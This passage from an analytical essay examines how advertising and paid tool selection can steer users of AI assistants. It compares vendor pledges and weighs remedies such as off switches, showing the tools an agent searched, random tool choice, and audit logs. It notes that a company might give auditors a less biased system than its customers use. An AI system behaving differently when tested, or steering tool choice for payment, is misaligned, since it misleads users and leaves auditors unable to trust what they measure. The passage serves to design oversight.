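| Amazon | Clicking a paid prompt may open its assistant or show an answer on the page | Advertisers pay when shoppers click the prompts |

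OpenAI's promise of answer independence covers the text of an answer, so it isn't broken by a paid link below the answer or by a Sponsored Agent that the user opens from an ad. OpenAI also said in January 2026 that it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent, which is relevant to closing offers. The teasers appeared about two months later. They may have been accidental, but they show that users can't rely on a stated aim without some way to check whether the product follows it.

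OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, could cover more of the user's next step. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including human agency. The model writes the offers at the end of its replies and chooses which tools to use, so a rule for the model can apply to both. Such a rule has less influence over an ad that separate software puts on the page. A general commitment to human agency also doesn't settle whether an agent should search one booking service or three.

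Anthropic's pledge is broader because it excludes sponsored links as well as paid influence on answers. The company has also said users, not advertisers, should initiate Claude's dealings with third parties, which comes closest to a promise about tool choice. But the pledge concerns advertising, so it doesn't rule out an unpaid bias towards a tool with a persuasive description.

Microsoft uses the whole conversation in a session to select an ad, then explains how the ad relates to the conversation in what it calls an "ad voice". The explanation may help users understand why they are seeing the ad, but it could also make following the ad feel like the natural next step. Amazon lets advertisers pause a prompt, but the Amazon Ads announcement mentions no similar control for shoppers.

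Perplexity says in its shopping policy that an algorithm ranks its product listings and that advertisers can't pay to appear among related products. This protects the order of the products from paid placement, but shoppers may still not learn which shops the system left out.

Qiu and Mei argue that companies have their own reason to do better, because a platform that can't describe or control the influence in its system risks losing users' trust. This incentive is probably strong for influence that people notice, such as ChatGPT's teasers, and weak for a tool choice they don't see.

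### Remedies

Off switches are easy to provide and leave people who like a feature alone, but most people keep the default. Suppose 5% of users turn off the Lisbon button. If they are typical users, the button still adds about 51 bookings per thousand people instead of 54. If the button were off by default and 5% turned it on, it would add about 3. But the people who turn it off are probably those least likely to press it, so an off switch might reduce bookings even less.

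Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, makes a similar criticism of Article 17. The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in, but this figure doesn't measure public opinion because it covers only people who already wanted regulation. Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that companies will make the controls annoying and people will blame the law, as happened with cookie banners.

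An off switch also doesn't suit tool use, because the agent has to choose some service. It would be better to show the user the choice. The interface could list the services the agent searched and the main ones it didn't, and let the user add one with a click. The software should take this list from its record of tool calls, because a model writing from memory might get it wrong. One task can involve dozens of calls, so showing them all would overwhelm the user. It seems reasonable to show only those that determine which products the user sees or who gets paid.

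Blankenstein and colleagues propose choosing at random among equivalent tools, which would prevent anyone from paying to be the final pick. This makes more sense for a currency converter, where any competent tool gives nearly the same result, than for booking services that list different hotels.

Audits could find influence that users can't see. An auditor would need to run the same requests with the commercial arrangements switched on and off, and to see which tools were available each time. Testing only the public product wouldn't be enough, because the commercial arrangements are always on there. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data for studying certain risks, but it doesn't require this of providers whose assistants fall outside those categories.

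A company could also give auditors a less biased system than the one its customers use, so auditors need to compare their test results with real use. A log could make this possible without storing complete conversations. For each request, it could record the available tools, the one the agent picked and whether anyone had paid. If service A got 90% of requests when it paid and 50% when it didn't, the auditor would have good reason to investigate. The log alone couldn't prove that the payment caused the difference, because the requests might have changed too. To test this, the auditor could rerun a sample of the requests with the payment switched off.
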